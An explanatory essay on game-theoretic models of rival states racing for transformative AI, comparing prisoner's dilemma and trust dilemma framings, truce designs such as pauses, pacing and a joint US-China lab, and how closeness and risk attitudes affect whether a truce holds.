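# Truce or race: the game theory of rival states competing for transformative AI

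## The contest and the games used to model it

A race for transformative AI is a competition between states to be the first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economic and military balance between them. Nearly everyone who writes about such a race has the United States and China in mind. Economists, philosophers and defence analysts use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask whether each country would do better by racing or by agreeing with the other not to. Much of their disagreement comes from the values they assign to the possible outcomes, which can be set out in a small table.

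### What the contest is over

The strongest form of transformative AI is superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. Much of the literature instead discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. People think either is worth racing for because it might give a state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overcome another state's defences, including its nuclear deterrent.

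Nuclear deterrence makes this hard to achieve, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack can deter a much stronger enemy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but will not risk a major American city to do so. They think AI could upset this deterrence only under two conditions. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because with gradual gains the other side could keep pace or step in to stop the project. It would also have to remove the other side's ability to threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions without defending them, since their aim is to criticise the case for racing on its own terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful. They suspect that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead of a rival, in which case a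 narrow lead would bring little benefit.

### Why the models have two players

More than two countries have an interest in AI, and the usual reason for modelling only two is cost. Katzke and Futerman expect only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories to be able to build superintelligence. That leaves the United States and its allies, with China as a possible competitor. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) accept that the world has many centres of power but defend using two players because so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

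Another simplification is to treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, assume that governments guide what their companies do. That is a strong assumption about the United States, where private firms build the leading systems. Some of the relevant theory is about firms. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising companies and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster costs a company only its future profits. A government would presumably also count the harm to its citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who take social losses into account find restraint easier to sustain.

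### One table, four outcomes

Suppose each state can either keep a truce, meaning an agreement to stop racing, or race. Two states with two options each make four outcomes. Here they are as one of the two states would describe them:

| | The rival keeps the truce | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps the truce** | Mutual truce | Waiting while the rival advances |
| **This state races** | Unanswered breakout | Mutual race |

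A breakout is a secret advance by one side during a truce. It goes unanswered if the other side never finds out, or finds out too late to respond.

The analysis then depends on how much each outcome is worth to each state. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) illustrates how such a payoff might be calculated. Survival is worth 1 to each country, whoever ends up in control, and sole strategic control is worth another 4. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. In a mutual truce each country keeps half the control, so it gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances while the other waits gets all of the control at a higher risk, so its payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The country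 that waits gets 0.6, and in a mutual race each gets 1.0. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The example is still useful for seeing how each input affects the payoffs. For instance, raising the value of sole control increases the payoff from breaking the truce faster than the payoff from keeping it.

Game theorists predict behaviour from payoffs by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather meet than go to their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one, and finding them does not show which one the players will reach. An equilibrium also need not be good for the players.

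### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following numbers to represent how advocates of racing see the AI contest. The first number in each cell is this state's payoff and the second is the rival's.

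| | The rival keeps the truce | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps the truce** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **This state races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps the truce, racing yields 4 and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Gan's payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: breakout, truce, race, waiting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but in its bad equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

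### The trust dilemma

Now swap the 4 and the 3, so that a mutual truce is worth more to a state than a successful breakout:

| | The rival keeps the truce | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps the truce** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **This state races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is still best for a state to race if its rival races, but it is now best to keep the truce if its rival does. The game therefore has two equilibria, a mutual truce and a mutual race. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman hold that the contest over superintelligence has this form. In their version, a state gets 10 from a mutual truce, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from keeping the truce while its rival races.

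A state might prefer a truce to winning mostly because the AI it wins with might be unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race could bring catastrophes. With this change alone, racing still beats restraint whatever the rival does. Racing stops being the better reply to a rival that holds back only when they also lower the breakout payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint then both have a payoff of 3 against such a rival, so a state is indifferent and the table sits on the border between the two games. To show that a truce would hold, one must therefore show that breaking it looks worse than keeping it, not just that a race would be terrible.

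Abraham and colleagues reduce the matter to one inequality. Let *A* be the value of getting to AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance that a country developing at its normal pace still arrives first against a rival that accelerates, which is somewhere below one half. And let *c* be the damage from riskier AI, which both countries suffer as soon as either of them accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

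(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before it counts the damage. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration. The gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. With damage of 1, accelerating alone is worth 7 and mutual restraint 6, so each country accelerates. With damage of 3, accelerating alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is still worth 6. The damage does nothing to discourage a country whose rival is already accelerating, since it will suffer that damage anyway. This is why the bad equilibrium survives in both games.

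What a truce would need depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a state sure of its rival's restraint would get its best payoff by cheating. A truce then requires something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections that are likely enough to catch a breakout in time. In a trust dilemma, confidence in the rival can be enough, but how much is needed depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. A state that wants the highest average payoff should keep the truce in the table above only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a one-in-nine chance is enough. Two analysts can therefore agree that the contest is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether a wary government should take the risk.

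### What a truce could consist of

The proposals grouped here under "truce" differ a good deal. The simplest is a pause, in which both sides stop advancing their AI capabilities for a time but continue safety research. Gan describes one such proposal, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

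The rivals could also advance at a slower common pace, which Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing". In their model, companies can choose any speed from a standstill to a sprint, and two that are level with each other can advance at the same rate as safety research. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development, and over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Pacing gives up less of the technology's benefit than a pause does, but it probably makes cheating harder to define, because an inspector has to tell permitted progress from too much progress.

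Under joint development, the rivals would build the technology together. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, suggest a laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would then get the most powerful systems at about the same time. A joint laboratory at the frontier would erase the leader's lead, which a pause would preserve, so a leader might accept a pause but refuse a joint laboratory.

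### What it means for rivals to be close

Closeness is just as hard to define. One measure is the capability gap, the distance between the two sides' best AI on some common scale. Gan's scale runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Roussel and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include computing power, research progress and national income. A second measure is each side's chance of winning if both race. A third is catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop advancing before the follower caught up.

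Two countries can be far apart in capability but have similar chances of winning. Modellers calculate those chances with a contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or capabilities into odds. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a modest lead nearly settles the race if it is clear what building superintelligence takes. The same lead leaves the odds much nearer to even if nobody knows what it takes, or whether it is possible at all.

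Catch-up time can mislead in another way. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind, meaning that the leader was at their current level six months ago, and calculates how long each needs to catch up if the leader halts. One follower has little computing power and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. It needs 12.0 months, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Another has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research. It needs 4.4 months. The leader therefore has almost three times as long to react to the first follower as to the second.

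National strength in AI depends on more than capability. Another model from RAND compares rival blocs on how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. A country could have the most advanced AI but trail in deploying it. This is partly why people disagree about how close the United States and China are today.

The literature divides over Goldstein and Salib's claim that, in a high-stakes contest for powerful military technology, a truce makes more sense "the closer the game". They argue that evenly matched rivals should call a truce. Others argue that a state should race, or keep its lead if it has one. A third group favors restraint because of the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both countries, whichever was ahead.

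## The case for a truce between evenly matched rivals

The claim that a truce makes more sense "the closer the game" was a response to a single Chinese AI model, DeepSeek's r1, released in late January 2025 according to US-China Today (2025). The model roughly matched o1, a recent reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. Until then, according to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, conventional wisdom held that the United States had a commanding lead, partly because American firms could afford enormous computing budgets. Observers compared the shock to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder.

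Goldstein and Salib drew the opposite conclusion. They doubted that China had caught up, since r1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model at the time. But they argued that if the two countries were evenly matched, each would have less reason to race than before.

### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile mark, against an opponent at mile zero, may reasonably run, because the opponent is very unlikely to cover ten miles before the leader covers half a mile. If both runners start at mile zero and can only win or lose, each should still run as fast as possible. But if they can agree to cancel the race, so that nobody gets the money and nobody dies, Goldstein and Salib think this is obviously the best choice.

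A country that thought it was comfortably ahead, and learns that it is level, must take seriously the possibility of losing. This lowers the expected value of racing, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their chances. It also widens the spread of likely outcomes, since ruin is now a serious possibility alongside total victory. That gives a risk-averse country, one that prefers a certain middling outcome to a gamble with the same average, a further reason to stop racing.

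The argument about expected value applies only to the United States. If one side must win, any fall in America's chance of winning is an equal rise in China's, so by the same reasoning r1 made racing more valuable to China. To show that racing is against the interests of both countries, Goldstein and Salib need the argument about risk, because the spread of outcomes widens for both as the odds approach even.

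Under a truce based on joint development, both countries would still get the economic growth and medical advances that transformative AI could bring. The follow-up essay *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) rejects AI disarmament as a "nonstarter" because it would sacrifice these benefits. A country that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but a country that gives up frontier AI loses the civilian benefits along with the weapons. The case for a truce is therefore stronger for joint development than for a long pause, which would be worth less to both sides.

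### Momentum

Unlike a footrace, competition over AI may have no finishing line, and the prize may depend on the size of the winner's lead. The Internet Governance Project (2025), commenting on r1, denied that there was a race to win and described AI as a continuing process of market development and technological change. Goldstein and Salib consider a version of the objection that is more favourable to racing, in which each addition to the lead is worth more than the one before. For example, AI that is 5 percent better than the rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI that is 10 percent better might bring an extra 20 percent. This could happen if AI speeds up economic growth and the country reinvests the gains in better AI.

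Competitions like this have what Goldstein and Salib call "momentum", meaning that each increase in a country's lead brings a larger gain than the last. They note that momentum gives a country more reason to race when it is already winning, but makes racing less attractive near a tie. In their example, the first 5 percent of lead brings a gain of 5, and the next 5 percent brings a gain of 15. Two evenly matched countries therefore gain the least from extra investment. Each can also match the other's investment, so that both spend a great deal and neither gets ahead.

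With the same numbers, a country that already has a 5 percent lead should turn down a truce that would freeze that lead. An even chance of doubling the lead or losing it is worth 10 on average, twice the value of its current lead.

The problem with this reply is that a country must gain a small lead before it can gain a large one. A small lead that brings little by itself may still be worth a large investment if it is likely to grow, as small leads are supposed to do in an AI takeoff. The case for a truce therefore depends heavily on whether the rival can match each investment, which is plausible if the two sides can see each other's progress but much less so if one can advance in secret. It is also an open question whether a small lead changes payoffs so little, and models in which each state chooses its own pace give conflicting results.

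### What a truce on equal terms requires

Goldstein and Salib give no formula. The simple model that follows is an original reconstruction of their argument, with illustrative numbers.

Let winning the race be worth 1 and losing it 0, and let *t* be the value each state puts on a truce with equal terms. If one state has a chance *p* of winning, racing is worth *p* to that state and 1 − *p* to its rival. Both accept the truce only if

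*t* ≥ the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

The leader has the better chance of winning, so its consent is harder to get. If winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a truce 0.6 to each side, a follower with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept the truce, but a leader with an 80 percent chance would refuse. The leader's chance is lowest, at 50 percent, when the two sides are evenly matched. Evening the odds can therefore make an unacceptable truce acceptable, but it can never make an acceptable one unacceptable. To this extent, Goldstein and Salib are right.

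How close the rivals have to be depends on *t*. Suppose that an equal truce gives each state half of what the winner would have got. A state that is indifferent to risk values half the prize at half, so *t* is 0.5. The truce is then just acceptable to both states at even odds, and the leader rejects it at any other odds. Risk-averse states accept a truce over a much wider range of odds. Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows, often the square root. Half the prize is then worth √0.5, or about 0.707, and both states accept an equal truce whenever *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.71, which includes the case where the leader is a two-to-one favourite.

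Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, derive a similar threshold in a different way. They study treaties that rely on tamper-resistant hardware attached to AI chips, which would let each side check how the other uses them. They value the treaty at 1, winning a race at no more than 1.5, and losing at 0, and assume at least a 10 percent chance that the race ruins both sides. Racing is then worth at most 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, where *p* is a state's chance of winning if ruin is avoided. This is less than the value of the treaty as long as *p* is below 0.74. The formula is meant for a state deciding whether to break an existing treaty, but Aarne and Petrie apply the same logic to joining one. They suggest that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. If winning is worth 1.5, however, a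 10 percent risk of ruin is too low to make that leader join, because racing would be worth 1.08. The risk would have to exceed one in six for the treaty to be worth more than racing.

### When the terms can vary

The runners in the analogy can only run or cancel. States can bargain over terms, and Aarne and Petrie note that a follower could offer concessions to a leader that finds an equal treaty unattractive. To see how much room there is, keep the square-root utility and let the two states divide the prize in any proportion. A share *s* is worth √*s*, so a state with a chance *p* of winning accepts any share of at least *p*². Its rival accepts any share of at least (1 − *p*)². What remains after both have had their minimum is

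1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is the surplus, the part of the prize that the two can bargain over.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the follower accepts | Surplus | Is an equal split acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | No |
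| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | No |

At *p* = 0.8, the leader accepts any share of at least 0.64 and the follower any share of at least 0.04. The leader would reject an equal split, but both would be better off than if they raced with any split that gives the leader between 0.64 and 0.96. The runner half a mile from the finish could also make a deal, since the opponent, who is almost certain to die, would presumably give up a lot to have the race called off.

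So the rivals need to be close only if the truce is on equal terms. Closeness does, however, increase the gain from a deal, from 0.32 of the prize at *p* = 0.8 to 0.5 at parity. In practice, a larger gain leaves more room for the cost of inspections and for disagreement about who would win. In this example the gain is exactly twice the variance of the race's outcome, so closeness increases it entirely through the spread of outcomes that Goldstein and Salib describe.

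*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) compares a winner-take-all fight with a settlement that divides the prize according to each side's chance of winning. It shows that any two risk-averse rivals prefer the settlement, whatever the odds, so the existence of a deal doesn't depend on the square root. With the numbers above, an 80–20 division is worth 0.89 to the leader and 0.45 to the follower, against 0.8 and 0.2 from racing. Risk-neutral rivals gain only if fighting would destroy part of the prize. If a race would destroy a tenth of it, a settlement saves that tenth whether the odds are 50–50 or 90–10, so being closely matched doesn't increase the gain.

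A race might well be destructive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could lead to a loss of human control over AI or to war, for instance by making each side fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Even states with no particular dislike of risk would have reason to avoid both.

International relations scholars have argued for decades about a similar question, whether peace is safer when power is evenly divided or when one state is much stronger. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, models two states that bargain over territory and can go to war if they don't like the offers. In his model, war is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches its power, so an even balance of power is safest only if the territory is also evenly divided. When the states' shares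 differ enough from their power, at least one state expects to gain by fighting.

Powell's result applies to Goldstein and Salib's proposal because they want a truce to preserve the current balance of power, which may be unequal. Suppose, for illustration, that the current balance gives the United States 60 percent of the prize and China 40 percent. With square-root utility, both would accept a truce on those terms if America's chance of winning a race were between about 0.37 and 0.77. The middle of that range is 0.57, so a truce that preserves an unequal balance is easiest to accept when the side with the larger share is also slightly favored to win the race.

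States may not be able to use the full range of deals in the table, partly because they need something to divide. In Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory, they would divide the computing power for running its models. The proposed split is roughly equal, but negotiators could just as easily agree to 60–40. If AI has momentum, though, a country with 60 percent of the computing power may not stay at 60 percent of the benefits for long.

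Another reason is resentment. A follower in a mathematical model may accept 4 percent of the prize, but a real state is much less likely to. Miettinen and colleagues (2019), in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics*, propose that people may experience a smaller share than the other side's as a loss. Since people often gamble to avoid losses, a disadvantaged party might escalate a conflict more as the outcome became riskier, whereas risk aversion implies it would escalate less.

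The follower may also expect to catch up, a possibility the table leaves out because it holds each side's chance of winning fixed. In the main cooperative equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that is behind races until it draws level, and only tied companies pause together. This supports Goldstein and Salib's emphasis on closeness, but only when disasters are likely enough. Otherwise, racing is the only equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even for tied companies.

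### If no truce is on offer

These arguments compare racing with a truce that the rival has agreed to and will keep, but two runners who cannot cancel their footrace should run as hard as they can. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this when they say that an intensified race makes no sense "while cooperation remains a live possibility". If cooperation is impossible, the horror of losing becomes a reason to race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when a catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

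It isn't clear how much of a truce the two governments would want. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* finds that American and Chinese interests coincide on human survival but diverge on relative gains and the distribution of power, which any agreement to divide the benefits of AI would have to settle. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says that neither country is likely to give up its ability to use AI offensively, for example to create cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws. That would rule out some kinds of truce, though perhaps not one that covers only the most advanced systems.

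A truce that both sides want could still fail. James Fearon's bargaining theory of war explains how rational states can miss deals that would benefit both, and Goldstein and Salib's follow-up essay identifies the problem for AI as credibility, since a country could promise to share its best model while secretly building a better one. The reconstruction above gives a rough idea of how much trust is needed. Suppose the truce holds with probability *q*, and the rival wins outright if it fails. An equal truce is then worth 0.707*q*. At parity, a state accepts if it thinks the truce is at least 71 percent likely to hold. A leader with a 60 percent chance of winning needs 85 percent confidence, and one with a 70 percent chance needs 99 percent.

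This gives closeness another advantage, but only if the chance that the truce will hold doesn't fall as the rivals draw level, and it may. Roussel and colleagues let each state decide separately whether to pause, and find that the temptation to sprint is strongest when the two are level. If so, closeness would reduce how confident a state needs to be that the truce will hold, but would also make it less likely to.

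### How bad it would be to lose

The loser of the footrace dies, but Goldstein and Salib make a more careful claim in their later essay, that second place "could mean annihilation" if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a milder premise, that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence. This would mean that the Chinese Communist Party had lost power or that China was no longer a great power. The Chinese government would see either as a disaster, but a country can survive both.

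Some people doubt that the winner would gain even this much. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they also collect reasons for scepticism. One fear is that superintelligence could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or providing a leak-proof missile defence. Fearon argues, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others think that espionage would soon erase a lead. Rendall and colleagues think the effects are very hard to predict.

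The case for an equal truce is weaker when losing is less bad. If winning is worth 1, the truce 0.7 and losing 0, both sides accept the truce for any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7. If losing is instead worth 0.4, racing at even odds is also worth 0.7, so the truce is barely acceptable at exact parity and the leader refuses it at any other odds. If losing is worth more than 0.4, both sides would rather race even at parity. Aarne and Petrie score defeat by a rival state the same as a shared catastrophe, but they admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which would make breaking a treaty somewhat more tempting than their model implies.

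Yet Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause are still competing, though more slowly and safely, and one of them can still win. Because a state that pauses can still lose, the prospect of a terrible defeat mainly makes each state afraid to hold back. Goldstein and Salib's truce rules out defeat, so it is worth more when defeat would be worse. Their argument therefore requires both that defeat would be terrible and that the truce reliably prevents it.

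### Whether leaders avoid risk

The argument also holds only if leaders dislike gambling with their country's future. If they like it, which can be represented by squaring the payoff where the earlier calculations took its square root, half the prize is worth only 0.25, and no odds make an equal truce acceptable to both states. Unequal terms don't help. At parity each state would demand about 71 percent of the prize to give up the race, so their demands add up to 141 percent. The total is lower at *p* = 0.8, at 134 percent, so a deal between two gamblers is harder to reach when they are closely matched.

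Aarne and Petrie's result is sensitive to the same assumption. They estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might value winning 2 to 10 times as much as the treaty. A state that cared mostly about keeping what it has would value the two about equally, a ratio near 1. They chose a ratio of 1.5 as a compromise, and they say that breaking the treaty becomes extremely tempting at 2 or above.

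There is some evidence on how politicians treat risk, though none of it is about AI. DIW Berlin (2013), a German economic research institute, compared surveys of members of the German parliament and the general population, and found that the politicians reported a considerably greater appetite for risk. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, an experiment, found politicians less risk-averse than students when they stood to gain and less inclined to gamble when they stood to lose. That result would put politicians closer than students to indifference to risk. When rivals are indifferent to risk, an equal truce with no other benefits works only if they are exactly evenly matched.

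The way a choice is described also seems to matter. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports a study in which the political scientist Peter Loewen's team gave 154 Belgian, Canadian and Israeli members of parliament a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. They could accept 400 deaths for certain or take a gamble with a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, which also averages 400 deaths. Between 68 and 82 percent in each country took the gamble, but only 34 to 53 percent did when the researchers described the same options more positively.

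This is a problem for an argument that began with r1. American leaders who were used to a comfortable lead might see an equal truce as losing that lead, and people facing losses tend to gamble. Chinese leaders might see the same truce as a gain. A truce could therefore be worse to propose when parity has just shocked the country that used to lead than when parity is long-standing, even though the odds are the same.

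A state's position in the race may matter more than its leaders' general attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. Their measured risk preferences did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for who was ahead and how the game had gone so far. If governments behave similarly, the follower might demand a larger share than the table of minimum shares suggests, and the leader might accept a smaller one.

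## The case for racing and for keeping a lead

Someone could agree that a truce would be better for both countries and still think the United States should race, because a government controls only its own choices. If China pauses, the United States wins by racing, and if China races, the United States loses by pausing. Racing is then what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever China does.

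Another argument is that a country well ahead of its rival can slow down to make its AI safe and still be ahead afterwards, which a country in a close race cannot do. People often combine this with the argument that racing is dominant, but if racing is dominant, a country should never slow down, whereas the safety argument is for getting ahead and then slowing down.

### Racing whatever the rival does

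The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is a precise version of the dominance argument. In the model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Only one develops AGI, but the other still benefits because it can adopt the technology. If either accelerates, both suffer damage from misuse, loss of control over AI, or conflict between great powers.

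The game in the RAND model is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than the damage *c*. Otherwise it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The two countries are identical, so they are as close as rivals can be, yet they still race if being first is valuable enough. Goldstein and Salib's runners avoid this because they can jointly cancel the footrace, whereas each country in the RAND model has to choose alone.

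Governments in the model act on their beliefs about these quantities, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments believe the same thing. They leave differing beliefs to future work, but their payoffs already imply that one government's fear of AI can't stop the race by itself. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is 2, and one government expects damage of 3 while the other expects damage of 1. The worried government would hold back if its rival did. But the rival will accelerate regardless, and once the worried government realises this, its best reply is to accelerate too.

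The case for racing is strongest if losing is about as bad as anything that could happen. The Lowy Institute article calls this situation the "suicide region". It concludes that ignoring the risk is rational there, since everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize.

This is true in the RAND model, but only because the damage is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. Suppose that accelerating is still worth 2, but one accelerating country causes damage of 1 and two cause damage of 4. A country should then accelerate if its rival holds back. If its rival accelerates, it should hold back, because joining in would gain it 2 but add 3 in damage. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Racing is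 no longer dominant, although each country would like to convince the other that it will race regardless.

### Returns earned along the way

The contest lasts for years, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*. If it arrives, the countries get the same payoffs as in the single-choice game, and the game ends. If it doesn't, each country collects an interim return from its progress so far and the game continues. This return is *C* if both countries keep to the baseline pace, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

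Suppose each country has to pick one pace and stick to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

The second bracket is the gain from accelerating alone, minus the damage. The right side is how much more a country earns per round under mutual restraint than by accelerating alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the interim returns then matter more.

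But this helps only if restraint earns more along the way. The opposite seems at least as likely, since a country that moves faster should have better products to sell, and in that case distant AGI makes restraint harder. Suppose the gain is 2 and the damage is 3, so that the single-choice game is a trust dilemma in which accelerating brings a net loss of 1. Suppose also that a lone accelerator earns an extra 0.2 per round. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the expected extra earnings total only 0.2, and restraint is still an equilibrium. If the chance is 10 percent, they total 1.8, which is more than the net loss, so restraint fails.

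The countries do better if they can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called the grim trigger, in which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Restraint holds if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, through the damage and the lower interim returns from then on, and the right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds.

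Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is 2 and the damage is 1, which makes the single-choice game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that the interim return is 1 under mutual restraint, 0.8 in a mutual race and 1.2 for a lone accelerator. Restraint is then never an equilibrium if the countries' paces are fixed, but if the countries can retaliate, it is an equilibrium as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given round.

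Two governments that both think AGI is many rounds away can deter each other from accelerating, but the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration, so better monitoring, like more distant AGI, makes deterrence easier. Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment is impossible without monitoring. In CFR's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, rejects the common belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. If he is right that China's pace depends on America's, the dominance argument fails, because it compares America's options while holding China's choice fixed.

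### From racing to sabotage

States can also get ahead by damaging the other side's project. In the other RAND model, Root begins with a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Mutual sabotage is worse than an ordinary race in one respect, because it uses resources to destroy technology rather than produce it.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI breakthroughs might make possible), repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play seems to conflict with Abraham and colleagues' finding that repetition can make cooperation possible. The two results are easier to reconcile if a breakthrough in one round can decide the contest, because the victim may then be unable to retaliate in the next. Conditions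 for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others, and the cooperation is aimed at nonproliferation.

### Using a lead to buy time

The argument that a lead improves safety became well known in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be fast and dangerous. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States some room to get through it safely, while a lead of a month or two would give it almost none. He called for American labs to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and for the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. Once it was clear that China could not win, the United States would offer it a share of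 the benefits. Goldstein and Salib would make their offer earlier, while the race is still close.

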